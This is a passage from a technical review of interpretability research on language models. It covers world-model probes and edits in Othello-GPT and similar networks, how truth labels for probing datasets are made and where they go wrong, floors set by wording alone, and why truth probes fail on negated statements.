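$$R = P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big), \qquad D_{\text{IB}} = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)\ne\phi(x')\big).$$

$R$ is high if the copies give the same answer for lists that lead to the same board, and $D_{\text{IB}}$ is high if they give different answers for lists that lead to different boards. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. The method depends only on whether two boards are equal, so it gives the same result for colour labels as for relative ones. The researchers drew the lists from 210 openings that contain the same ten moves in different orders, because otherwise a network could score well based only on which moves players had made.

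Their Othello transformer predicted a legal move 99.9 percent of the time. It scored 0.703 on $R$ and 0.624 on $D_{\text{IB}}$. A transformer that started from random weights scored higher on both, at 0.708 and 0.843. Training on Othello had not made their transformer more likely to generalise by board.

Training seems to have made the network generalise partly by legal moves. $D_{\text{IB}}$ was 0.458 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for pairs with different legal moves, and the other four kinds of network showed the same pattern. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned networks to output the board itself. When the predicted board was wrong, it often still had exactly the same legal moves as the true board.

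A network can score low on this test even if its activations contain the whole board. Suppose they also record the order of moves. A network fine-tuned on 100 coin-toss labels could fit them using either the board or the order, and using the order would lower its score on $R$. So a low score shows that the network retains information besides the board, but not that it lacks the board. $D_{\text{IB}}$ also penalises a network for giving similar answers to boards that differ in one or two squares. That is a mistake when the labels are coin tosses, but it would be sensible for most questions about a board.

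Vafa and colleagues' own results on less arbitrary tasks support this reply. They fine-tuned networks to predict which colour has more discs, which half of the board has more black discs, and whether black has more discs along the edges.

| Task | Transformer from random weights | Transformer trained on Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Majority colour | 75.4 | 95.6 |
| Top or bottom half | 85.5 | 96.5 |
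| Edge squares | 96.7 | 99.6 |

These are accuracies in percent. Training on moves clearly helps the network answer new questions about the board. Vafa and colleagues emphasise another pattern in the same data, that types of network with better bias scores tend to do better on these tasks.

Their example from physics is harder to answer. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it predicted new orbits almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$. The search found a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems, although it recovered the correct law from a simple model that received the true masses and positions. The transformer had learned to predict orbits accurately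 without representing the state in a form from which it could easily learn forces. This doesn't make its orbit predictions any less accurate, and the Othello result likewise doesn't undo the evidence from edits that the network uses its representation of the board to choose moves.

### Many local rules

The board edits do not show how the network works out the board. As *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* recounts, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that many neurons in Othello-GPT follow narrow rules. One neuron in an early layer responds when a player has just moved to A4 while B4 and C4 hold discs, and pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This rule is unreliable because A4 may have been legal due to a line in another direction, and then the discs on B4 and C4 might not flip. Presumably other neurons correct such cases. Lin and colleagues also found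 neurons in the middle layers that detect particular patterns of discs that make a move legal.

The 2025 study automates the search. For each neuron, it trains a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, to predict how active the neuron is. Each prediction uses at most four questions, which concern the contents of each square, the latest move and the discs it flipped. In layer 5, the trees accounted for more than 70 percent of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves well when the researchers replaced these neurons with their trees, but did much worse when they removed the neurons.

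They also tested individual rules. For each of the 60 playable squares, they switched off the neurons that respond to one line of discs that makes a move there legal. Averaged over all squares, the probability of the move fell by 0.057 when that line made it legal, and by 0.031 when a different line did. For the 48 squares away from the centre, the probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 percent of cases where that line made the move legal, and in 8 percent of the others. These neurons matter, but switching them off usually didn't eliminate the move, so the network must have other ways of predicting it.

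Vafa and colleagues cite Lin's finding as support for their view that the networks rely on heuristics rather than on the state of the board. The 2025 study of neurons presents it as evidence of rule-like reasoning based on an internal board. The second reading fits the details better. The early neuron changes the board representation, and the later neurons take the contents of squares as input, so the local rules describe how the network computes and uses a board. But these rules count against the stronger claim that the network learned one general flanking rule and applies it everywhere. A collection of special cases can be almost perfect on ordinary games and still fail in unusual positions, and neither probe accuracy nor the average legality of moves would reveal those failures.

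### Comparing networks without probes

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) object to probing because a probe can pick up spurious correlations and does not show how a network arranges its information as a whole. Separate probes for the board's 64 squares can all succeed without revealing whether the network represents neighbouring squares as neighbours.

Yuan and Søgaard instead trained seven kinds of language model on Othello moves, including GPT-2, BART, Mistral and LLaMA-2, and compared the models' activations with each other. If $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the activations of two models, the method finds the linear map $W$ that minimizes $\lVert WF_1 - F_2\rVert$, then measures how similar the mapped activations are to $F_2$. One version learns $W$ from matching positions in 1,000 games, while the other is given no matched pairs and infers the matches itself.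 Similarity ranged from 69 to 93 percent with matched pairs and from 73 to 97 percent without them. They conclude that the models converge on the same representation of the board, and they consider this stronger evidence than the probes provided.

It is weaker in one important respect, because the method shows that two networks are similar but not what they have in common. They might share a record of which squares players have used, or just a count of the moves. The networks in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games each, and those trained on random games still chose an illegal move between 27 and 38 percent of the time. BART and Mistral reached the highest similarity, 97 percent, when each chose an illegal move about a third of the time, so what they shared was not yet enough to play Othello reliably.

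Yuan and Søgaard also asked their models for two moves in a row. With the full set of random games, error rates were below 0.1 percent for a single move but between 2.8 and 6.2 percent for two. This supports the argument that one-move tests make a network's grasp of the game look better than it is.

### One list of moves, two correct boards

Chawla and colleagues' networks provide a better test of whether the arrangement of the board is more than a by-product of the moves. They trained each mixed network on 40 million games, half from one version of Othello and half from another. In one pairing, Classic and Iago, the rules are identical but the vocabulary is scrambled, so the same token refers to different squares in the two versions.

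The probe directions for the two games looked unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03, where 1 means the same direction. After Chawla and colleagues rotated one set to fit the other, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for shuffled directions rotated in the same way. Alignment scores in general should be read with caution, because fitting a rotation can make unrelated directions look fairly similar. The researchers then fed Classic games to the network and applied a single rotation to its activations at one layer. The network predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly at any layer they chose except the last, so it had learned one arrangement of the board for two unrelated vocabularies.

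Many lists of moves are legal both in standard Othello and in the variant that flips only the outermost discs of a line. For the same list, the two games' programs can label the same square differently, each correctly for its own game. If nothing in the list reveals which game it came from, the researcher's label depends on which set of games the list was in.

The best prediction for such a list combines both boards:

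$$P(x\mid s)=\sum_{g} P(g\mid s)\,\frac{\mathbb{1}[x\in V(s,g)]}{|V(s,g)|},$$

where $V(s,g)$ is the set of legal moves after list $s$ in game $g$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if move $x$ is in that set and 0 otherwise. Suppose both games are equally likely, with ten legal moves in one and eight in the other. A move that is legal in both should get a probability of $0.05 + 0.0625 = 0.1125$, and one that is legal only in the first should get 0.05.

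Chawla and colleagues report that the network uses a shared representation for squares where the games agree and different ones where the rules are likely to conflict. They also found a mechanism in the middle layers that represents which game is in progress. When they steered it, the network applied the other game's rules to the same ambiguous list. This is good evidence that the network uses what it represents, which includes the game as well as the board. A researcher with labels for only one of the games would find the board but miss the mechanism that determines which rules apply.

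### States that a probe can read but not set

*When Generative Models Act as Simulators* examines whether a researcher can use a network as a simulator by setting its internal state and getting the right next prediction. The study keeps the network's design the same and changes the world it learns from. Besides standard Othello, it uses variants without flipping and variants where players may put a disc next to any disc of their own colour. It also introduces Rayworld, in which two discs drift across a flat area in front of an observer. Each frame is a row of 128 readings, one for each ray from the observer, showing which disc, if any, the ray hits. The network predicts the next frame without ever receiving the discs' positions, which the Rayworld simulator records.

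Two of the editing methods use probes, following either the directions of a linear probe or the gradients of a nonlinear one. The third, an inverse map, is a small network trained to produce an activation from a given world state, and the researchers overwrite the existing activation with its output. To score an edit, they compare the new prediction with what the simulator produces with and without the same change:

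$$\text{Edit Index} = \frac{d_{\text{unedited}} - d_{\text{edited}}}{d_{\text{unedited}} + d_{\text{edited}}}.$$

Here $d_{\text{edited}}$ is the output's distance from the simulator's edited outcome and $d_{\text{unedited}}$ is its distance from the original outcome, counting only the parts of the output that should change. The index runs from −1 (no effect) to +1 (a perfect edit). In the table, probe skill is the share of a simple guess's error that a linear probe removes.

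| World | Probe skill | Linear edit | Gradient edit | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent placement, with flipping | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no flipping | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flipping | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld, disc positions | 0.872 | −0.10 | −0.16 | +0.59 |

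The probe gets a perfect score in the world where every edit fails. In that world, each square can only ever hold one colour, so the network has no reason to represent colour separately from the square. A probe on a randomised network, or on the list of moves itself, also scores 1.000, so the probe on the trained network cannot beat these baselines.

However, an edit can fail even when the network uses the fact. With adjacent placement and no flipping, legal moves still depend on colour, yet all three methods fail. When the researchers fitted the inverse map to a single point in the game instead of to all moves at once, its score rose to +0.86, so the network was using the colours, but in a form that the general editors could not set.

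In Rayworld, the inverse map works where the probes don't, but the researchers doubt that the network represents positions the way the simulator does. A rough version of the next frame appears about a third of the way through the layers, which is also where the inverse map starts to work. They hypothesize that the network shifts recent frames along and refines the result, without first computing the discs' positions. If so, the inverse map would work by writing part of the next frame.

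They explain these differences with a concept called the causal state. Two histories $h$ and $h'$ belong to the same causal state if

$$P(\text{future}\mid h)=P(\text{future}\mid h').$$

A network needs no finer distinctions than these to predict as well as possible, though it may keep some. A transformer can reread its whole input at every step, so it has little need to condense its history into a single state. The researchers tested this with an eight-ray version of Rayworld in which the viewpoint changes from frame to frame. The network had to form its internal state before it received the next viewpoint, then render the frame from that state alone. The score for linear edits rose from +0.21 to +0.55, and the score for gradient edits rose from −0.07 to +0.42. The improvement disappeared when the rendering step could also read the history.

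### Facts that nobody listed

The Rayworld study also changed the labels while keeping the network the same. The new labels recorded how a disc appears to the observer (which rays it covers and how many) instead of its position. In the eight-ray world, the score for gradient edits rose from −0.07 to +0.46. Some of the gain came from using categories instead of continuous numbers, since a plain grid of positions also helped, but the labels based on appearance helped most. The position labels were exactly right, as the colour labels were in Othello, but another correct description suited the network better.

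In each case the researchers had to think of the alternative before they could test it. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their inductive bias probe, which can compare a network only with a world model that somebody has specified. They found the grouping by legal moves because they suspected it and wrote a test for it. Probes for the 64 squares of an Othello board predict only the state of each square, so they would not reveal whether the network also represents which of two sets of rules is in force.

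## Where do labels for real text come from, and how far can they be trusted?

In Othello and the text worlds, researchers could probe for almost any fact they thought of, because a program could compute it. Each of these worlds has a closed list of propositions, a truth value for every proposition at every point, and a procedure that calculates those values. Ordinary text has none of these. Two sentences show the difficulty: "Mara put the key in the drawer. When she came back, the drawer was open."

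Suppose annotators are labeling in(key, drawer). After the first sentence, they would all answer "true". After the second, three careful annotators could give three different answers. One answers "true", because things usually stay where people put them and the text doesn't mention anyone taking the key. Another answers "unknown", because the text leaves out what happened while Mara was away. The third answers "false", because a writer who mentions an open drawer at this point probably means somebody has taken the key.

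TextWorld follows the first annotator's rule, since a fact there holds until a command deletes it. The rule is safe in TextWorld because the program records every event, but it is less safe for stories, which leave most events out. The second annotator's answer fits the strict definition of an information state, in which a proposition is true only if it holds in every situation compatible with the text. But under that definition, nearly every everyday inference is "unknown". Annotators therefore have to decide, without a procedure to follow, how much a reasonable reader may assume.

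A story also has no fixed list of propositions to label. The same two sentences bear on whether Mara had locked the drawer, whether anyone else was in the room, and whether she was surprised. In TextWorld, any proposition missing from the program's list of facts is false, but one missing from a story may be false, unimportant or too obvious to mention.

If the passage comes from a witness statement, the key was either in the drawer or not, even if nobody can now find out. In a novel, there may be no fact about whether it was there unless the author supplies one later. Annotators could vote in both cases, but their votes would record how they read the passage, not where the key was.

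### Why a sentence may have no clear label

The key is missing from the text because of what the writer left implicit. Other sentences are hard to label for other reasons.

| Source of doubt | Example | What the annotator has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit facts | "She paid the waiter and left." | Did she eat? |
| Unreliable narrator | "I never touched the key," Tom said. | Is Tom telling the truth? |
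| Fiction | A detective story never mentions the detective's height. | Is he over six feet tall, or is there no answer? |
| Vagueness | "The drawer was nearly full." | How full is nearly full? |
| Dispute | "Sevastopol is in Ukraine." | Whose border counts? |
| Change over time | "Pluto is a planet." | True when? |
| Actual or described world | "Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street." | True in the stories, or in London? |

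Written instructions can remove some of these doubts. They can specify a date for the sentence about Pluto and, for the one about Holmes, state that labels concern the described world. A rule can also make labels for vague or disputed sentences consistent, although a different rule would be just as defensible. Implicit facts and unreliable narrators are harder because each passage needs its own judgement.

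Most researchers who probe for truth have avoided these problems by using single sentences instead of narrative, and by choosing facts about the real world that somebody has already recorded.

### Sentences made from tables

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, found no dataset of clearly labeled sentences on several unrelated topics, so they built one. They started from tables of cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals and companies, drawn from sources such as Wikipedia and the Forbes list of large companies. A program filled a template with an item and one of its properties to make a true sentence, for example "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". To make a false one, it took the property from another row at random, which gave hydrogen the atomic number 34. If the two values matched, it drew again.

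This method takes little effort, and the labels are as reliable as the table if each property has only one correct value. The program checks only that the new value differs from the one in the table, so it can't detect when both are correct. If a company makes both cars and engines and the table lists only cars, the program may produce a true sentence about engines and label it false.

For a sixth topic, scientific facts, Azaria and Mitchell asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and then for the opposite of each. Two people checked the results, and the researchers removed 48 facts that at least one checker had questioned. This left 612 sentences, so if each fact counts as one sentence, the checkers questioned roughly one in fourteen. The whole dataset has 6,084 sentences.

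Marks and Tegmark (2023) chose their facts more carefully in *The Geometry of Truth*. Their city statements use only cities with more than 500,000 people in widely recognised countries, and leave out city-states and cities that share a name with another on the list. For the statements about Spanish words, Marks, who speaks Spanish, deleted by hand every word with several good translations. That removes the kind of error that the companies table allows.

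Marks and Tegmark also controlled how often each country appears in false sentences. Suppose that a fifth of the cities are in China and that the list has 50 countries. If the program drew false countries with equal probability, about 92 percent of the sentences ending in "China" would be true, and a probe could score well by recognising the word. They instead drew each false country in proportion to how often it appears in the true sentences, which would lower that figure to about 55 percent.

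Labels for compound sentences follow from the labels of their parts. For "It is the case both that $A$ and that $B$", Marks and Tegmark made each part true with probability $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, because

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt2} = \frac12.$$

For "either $A$ or $B$", they made a fraction $1 - 1/\sqrt{2}$ of the parts true, which also makes half of the compounds true. If half of the parts had been true, a probe that always answered "false" would have been right on three quarters of the "and" sentences.

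A table can supply labels only for propositions that fit its columns. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), for example, takes its facts from Wikidata, a public database of triples such as (France, capital, Paris), and keeps only relations whose correct answer is objectively verifiable. That rule allows capitals and atomic numbers but excludes most of what people argue about and everything that is true only within a particular story.

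Even simple factual labels can be disputed. One of Marks and Tegmark's sample sentences is "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", labeled "true". Most governments would agree, but Russia has controlled the city since 2014 and claims it. The label follows the database that supplied the list of cities, and it includes no indication that it is less certain than the label for Baghdad.

### Keeping the facts that a model knows

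A correct label may still be unsuitable for a probe if the model has never encountered the fact. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to Azaria and Mitchell's dataset. They also object that many of its false sentences are absurd, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", and that some properties have very few possible values. An element's standard state can only be solid, liquid or gas, while a city could be in any of dozens of countries.

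They therefore let the model under study help choose the sentences. For each fact, their program puts every value in the table into the template and measures the sentence's perplexity, which is low when the model gives the words a high probability. It then draws false sentences at random but favours those with low perplexity, so that they are plausible. It drops the fact altogether unless the true sentence is among the $k$ lowest, where

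$$k = \alpha\,|C|,$$

$|C|$ is the number of candidate sentences, and $\alpha$ is a fraction that the researchers choose. For example, with 50 candidate countries and $\alpha = 0.1$, the correct country would have to rank in the top five.

*Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) filters Azaria and Mitchell's sentences more strictly. It studies whether a larger model will lie about things it knows, so it keeps a sentence only if a smaller model from the same family gives the correct answer a probability above 0.85.

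Both filters are reasonable for their purpose, but they change what a score means. A probe that does well on the remaining sentences does well on facts the model already handles correctly, which is little evidence of how it does on other facts. The filters also catch only some label errors. They remove a sentence with a wrong label if the model gets the fact right, but keep it if the label matches a common misconception. Sentences meant to be false are also more likely to be true by accident if they use plausible values instead of random ones. For example, the car company is more likely to make engines than to run a bank.

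Servedio and colleagues closely reproduced Azaria and Mitchell's results using the released sentences. They couldn't regenerate those sentences because the original program drew its false values without a fixed random seed. On more realistic sentences, they only partly confirmed the earlier findings, and they report that probes still have trouble with statements that a model itself wrote.

### Coordinates and dates

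Maps and catalogues list many facts that are numbers, such as coordinates and dates. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) uses six datasets of such facts. Three contain names of places in the world, the United States and New York City, labelled with latitude and longitude. The other three contain names of historical figures, labelled with year of death; titles of songs, films and books, labelled with release date; and *New York Times* headlines, labelled with publication date. Each dataset has about 20,000 to 40,000 entries.

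They ran each name through Llama-2 language models, saved the activation at the name's last token, and fitted a linear probe to predict the numbers. For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.91 on world places and 0.36 on New York places. More flexible probes did hardly any better.

These labels involve conventions too. The world set includes the Caspian Sea and the Canary Islands, where a single point has to represent a large area, and dates of death from the first millennium BC are often estimates. Such errors are probably small compared with the distances and centuries the probes must distinguish. Selection matters more, because Gurnee and Tegmark dropped world places with fewer than 5,000 Wikipedia page views in three years, or about five a day, so the result concerns places that people look up.

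The labels can also supply structure that the model lacks. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a model might represent only which country a place is in. Let $m_c(x)$ be 1 if place $x$ is in country $c$ and 0 otherwise. A linear probe could then learn

$$\text{predicted latitude}(x) = \sum_c (\text{average latitude of } c)\; m_c(x),$$

which puts every French town at the centre of France. The overall score would be high, but the map would have come from the labels.

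To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without any places from one country, then used them to predict where those places are. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places' predictions that land closer to its true location than its own prediction does, so random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, leaving out the country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe usually put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position. They call this weak evidence that the model represents location itself, but note that features for regions larger or smaller than countries could produce the same result. For New York, leaving out a borough raised the error from 0.26 to 0.43, which is close to random guessing.

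### Human judges

When no table covers a sentence, people can look up whether it is true. Azaria and Mitchell did this for sentences written by the language model OPT-6.7b. They gave the model true statements, let it write a sentence after each, and discarded sentences that made no factual claim. Three judges then checked the remaining 245 on the web, and the majority decided each label.

On average the judges agreed 97.82 percent of the time. Because people who guess also agree fairly often, researchers usually report Cohen's kappa as well:

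$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. About half of the sentences were true, so $p_e$ is about 0.5, and $\kappa$ comes to about 0.96, where 1 is perfect.

If the judges' mistakes were independent, a disagreement rate of 0.0218 would imply almost perfect labels. Two judges who each err at rate $q$ disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$, which equals 0.0218 when $q \approx 0.011$. The majority of three is wrong only if at least two err on the same sentence, which has a probability of about $3q^2$, or 0.04 percent. The expected number of wrong labels among 245 sentences would therefore be less than 0.1.

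Yet Azaria and Mitchell themselves question some of the unanimous labels. All three judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, although it is true in winter. Judges who search the same web pages and read a sentence the same way will make the same mistakes. So high agreement shows that the instructions were clear and the judges careful, but it doesn't put an upper limit on the error rate.

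Researchers can also use disagreement to decide what to discard. For one of their test sets, Marks and Tegmark took statements that GPT-3 wrote and people labelled true, false or neither, and kept only those that every labeller had called true or every labeller had called false. Even so, the set labels "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable" as true, which is correct in botany but not in cooking. Marks and Tegmark warn that some of the statements are ambiguous. The filter also removes sentences on which people differ, so a high probe score on the rest doesn't show how the probe would classify a contested claim.

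### Another model as the judge

Language models label text faster and more cheaply than people. Azaria and Mitchell asked the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to mark each of the same 245 sentences true or false. Its labels matched the human labels 84.4 percent of the time (a kappa of 0.69) and differed on about 38 sentences. If all of those differences were random errors by GPT-4, a perfect probe would score only 84.4 percent against GPT-4's labels.

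That comparison put GPT-4 at a disadvantage, because the judges had searched the web and GPT-4 was prompted only for a verdict. GPT-4 is also more than three years old, and a current model with a search engine would presumably do much better. If labelling models tend to choose easily confused answers, as the 2026 study of machine-labelled training data suggested, the type of error may matter more than the error rate.

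Labels from a language model also pose a risk specific to probing, because the labelling model and the probed model have usually learned from much the same text and may share misconceptions. A probe that picks up the probed model's mistake is then scored as correct if the labelling model made the same one. Chalmers has a similar reservation about a 2024 study of features inside Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. The study used Claude itself to judge what the texts and pictures contained, which he calls "somewhat questionable". People could independently check a sample of the labels to at least measure the problem, although they may share some of the misconceptions.

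### What the wording gives away

Even when every label is correct, the choice of examples may let a probe score well without relying on the fact it is meant to detect. *How High Is 0.6?* computes a floor for several published probes, which is the score a classifier can reach from short runs of letters or words in the input, without a language model. In principle, the letters of a name contain everything the language model received as input, but the classifier can learn only from the probe's training examples, while the language model was trained on a large part of the web.

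The table compares these floors with Gurnee and Tegmark's linear probes on the largest model. All scores are $R^2$. The last column gives the share of the headroom the probe recovers, with the unknown ceiling set to 1.

| Names | Floor from spelling | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| New York places | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
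| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.54 |

Spelling predicts a good deal about location, because the US set contains strings such as "Iowa's Dallas County" and place names around the world tend to follow the spelling of the local language. The world probe still recovers most of the location information that spelling doesn't predict, so the claim that it relies on more than spelling is well supported.

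The probe's scores are not evidence that the model has a map of New York, though it may still have one. Many names in the New York set include a borough or a street number, and the probe's score of 0.36 lies inside the floor's 95 percent confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37. The smallest Llama-2 model scored 0.22, below the interval. Because the largest model did best on New York, Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that larger models might eventually form detailed maps of individual cities. Garg replies that larger models may just make better use of the same clues in the names.

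How researchers split the data also affects the floor. The floor for songs, films and books may be so low because each creator's works are either all in the training set or all in the test set. A classifier therefore cannot learn the dates of some of a band's songs and then use the band's name to date its other songs in the test.

Labels can be indisputably correct and still be predictable from wording alone. The clearest case is Marks and Tegmark's number statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", which use 45 numbers between 51 and 99 and are labelled by arithmetic. A classifier that uses only the wording reaches 0.99 accuracy on "larger than" statements and 0.97 on "smaller than" statements. For "larger than", it can learn that a sentence beginning with "ninety" is usually true and one ending in "than ninety" is usually false. These patterns carry over to the test pairs,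 which are new but use the same number words. A high probe score within either set is therefore almost no evidence that the model represents truth.

The results were similar for probes of a chatbot user's age, gender, education and social status, which Chen and colleagues (2024) trained on conversations that language models had written to fit each label. The floor and the probe both reach 0.98 for age, and they are within two points of each other for the other attributes. Garg concludes that these scores can neither establish nor rule out that the chatbot represents its user, because the invented users almost state their age outright in what they write.

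The wording of the city statements reveals much less about their labels. Predicting from wording alone scores 0.46, slightly below the 0.50 expected from guessing, so balancing the country names worked. The score is 0.53 for Azaria and Mitchell's company statements, which Marks and Tegmark also used, and 0.62 for the GPT-3 statements that people labelled. This last score shows that using human labels and varied sentences doesn't remove clues in the wording.

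Testing a classifier on a different set of statements from the one it was trained on is a stronger check, because the clues usually change. When Garg trained the wording classifier on "larger than" and tested it on "smaller than", it got every answer wrong, since a large first number now makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark's probe on the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 got only 7 percent right on the same test. Although every training label was correct, the probe had apparently learned which number was bigger rather than whether the sentence was true. On the 70-billion-parameter model, 55 percent of answers were right, little better than guessing.

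Probes trained on both kinds of comparison did far better. On statements about the meaning of Spanish words, they were 97 percent accurate on both models, while the wording classifier scored 49 percent, about chance. After training on city statements and their negations, probes scored 96 and 99 percent on negated translations, and the wording classifier scored 50. Label errors are unlikely to explain the first of these results, because the training labels came from arithmetic and a Spanish speaker had checked the test set, so the two sets have no obvious mistakes in common. But both sets consist of facts that hardly anyone disputes. As Marks and Tegmark acknowledge, such labels would be the same if they recorded what educated people believe instead of what is true.

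## Does a probe trained on true sentences find what the model takes to be true?

A probe that separates true statements from false ones might detect from the model's activations whether a statement is true, or only whether the model treats it as true. Researchers often call what the model treats as true its belief, though the word need not imply anything about minds.

In Othello, the difference between what is true and what the model takes to be true hardly matters. The network trained on random games almost never picks an illegal move, so it is rarely wrong about the squares that decide its next move, and labels for the true board are also labels for the board as the network represents it. Language models make many more mistakes, so whether a sentence is true is a less reliable label for whether the model takes it to be true.

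Training a probe on truth labels favours one that departs from the model's beliefs where they are false, because a probe that accurately reports a false belief is marked wrong. Suppose a model is right about 850 of 1,000 statements. A probe that read its beliefs perfectly would score 85 percent. A probe that scores 95 percent makes only 50 mistakes, so it must be right about at least 100 of the 150 statements that the model gets wrong. On those 100, it is tracking something other than belief. It may use clues in the wording, or the activations may contain evidence that the model does not use when it answers.

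A score of 85 percent would not prove that a probe reads beliefs either, since its 150 mistakes might not be the same as the model's. Only statements the model is wrong about can show whether a probe tracks truth or belief. Most datasets contain few of them, because researchers choose well-known facts or filter out facts the model doesn't know. Using such statements also requires evidence of the model's beliefs that doesn't come from the probe. This evidence is usually the model's answers, which can change with how a question is asked.

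Truth has other rivals besides belief. The table gives a case that would separate each one from truth.

| What a probe might track | A case where it differs from truth |
|---|---|
| The model's belief | A misconception that the model learned in training |
| Plausible wording | A false sentence made of words that often occur together |
| Agreement with the context | A false claim that follows several other false claims |
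| The speaker's view | A flat-earther's statement that the Earth is flat |

"Paris is in France" is true and familiar, almost any speaker would accept it, and the model presumably represents it as true. A probe trained on sentences like this could be detecting any of these properties.

### Adding "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes, which are small nonlinear networks, on LLaMA 30b. They then negated some of the test statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and reversed their labels. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of the best of ten probes at the last of the model's 60 layers.

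| Topic | Original statements | Negated, no negations in training | Negated, after training on the originals and another topic's negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
| Companies | 72.2 | 55.5 | 56.7 |

If adding "not" had no effect on a probe's output, the probe would score about 17 percent on the negated facts, because every answer it had right would become wrong. The score was 40.8 percent, which is higher but still below chance, so the negation changed the probes' output without reliably reversing it. Extra training helped only a little, and no probe exceeded 63 percent on negated statements at any of the three layers tested.

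Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in slightly different sentences. They accept that more negated examples would likely produce better probes, but they also object on conceptual grounds that researchers can train only on statements that they can label confidently and that the model is in a position to know. Among such statements, truth nearly coincides with other properties, such as being commonly believed or appearing in many textbooks. To separate truth from all of these, researchers would need statements on which common opinion and the textbooks are wrong, which are the hardest to label.

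The objection is hardest to answer in the case of textbook opinion. Popular misconceptions are easier to deal with, because experts have refuted many of them and researchers can add them to the training data with correct labels.

Marks and Tegmark answered the negation problem by training on city statements together with their negations, after which their probes handled negated statements on another topic almost perfectly. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth Is Universal*, explained why affirmative statements alone are not enough. As Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, describe it, the explanation involves two directions. Let $\tau$ be $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let $p$ be $+1$ for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one. The activation is then roughly

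$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P,$$

where $\mu$ is an average activation. The general direction $t_G$ separates true from false in both kinds of sentence. The polarity direction $t_P$ separates them one way in affirmative sentences and the opposite way in negated ones. Since $\tau p$ is positive whenever a sentence would be true without its "not", $t_P$ tracks whether Paris goes with France, regardless of what the sentence claims about them.

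If all the training sentences are affirmative, $p$ is always 1 and the probe learns something close to $t_G + t_P$. When the two directions are at right angles, its score for a negated sentence is

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot \tau\,(t_G - t_P) = \tau\left(\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2\right).$$

The probe therefore classifies negated sentences correctly if $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$, and reverses their labels if $t_P$ is longer. When the training set has equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences, $t_P$ no longer helps to predict the labels, so the probe learns $t_G$.

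Poulis and colleagues tested this at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounted for about 38 percent of the truth-related variation in the activations and $t_G$ for about 10 percent. As the formula predicts, probes trained on affirmative city statements in layers 4 to 10 ranked the negated ones almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0. At layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues had looked, the two directions accounted for about the same amount of variation. In the middle layers $t_G$ accounted for more, and probes trained only on affirmative statements also worked well on negated ones. The network seems to represent whether the city and country match in earlier layers and to take account of the "not" in later ones.

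This does not fully explain the earlier failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann used layers 52 to 60 of 60, where the general direction should dominate. Their model was older, their probes were nonlinear, and their training statements were more varied. Any of these differences could be responsible.

### Facts that take several steps

Poulis and colleagues also varied how much work it takes to decide whether a statement is true. Probes could read the truth of a single claim about a city, or of two claims joined by "and", from the early to middle layers. For sums such as "37 + 15 = 52", and for claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names, they could do so only from much later layers. Truth was readable earlier in a counting task with two cities, but the model could solve that task by checking both claims without counting.

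Overall, they find that truth directions are reliable mainly for recalled facts and become unreliable when the model has to compute and store intermediate results. We would expect this if probes read beliefs, because a model that hasn't worked out a sum has no belief about it for a probe to find. But the labels record only whether the sum is correct, so a low score could mean either that the model doesn't know the answer or that it represents the answer differently from a recalled fact. Checking the model's own answers to the same sums would help separate these explanations.

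### Unusual wording

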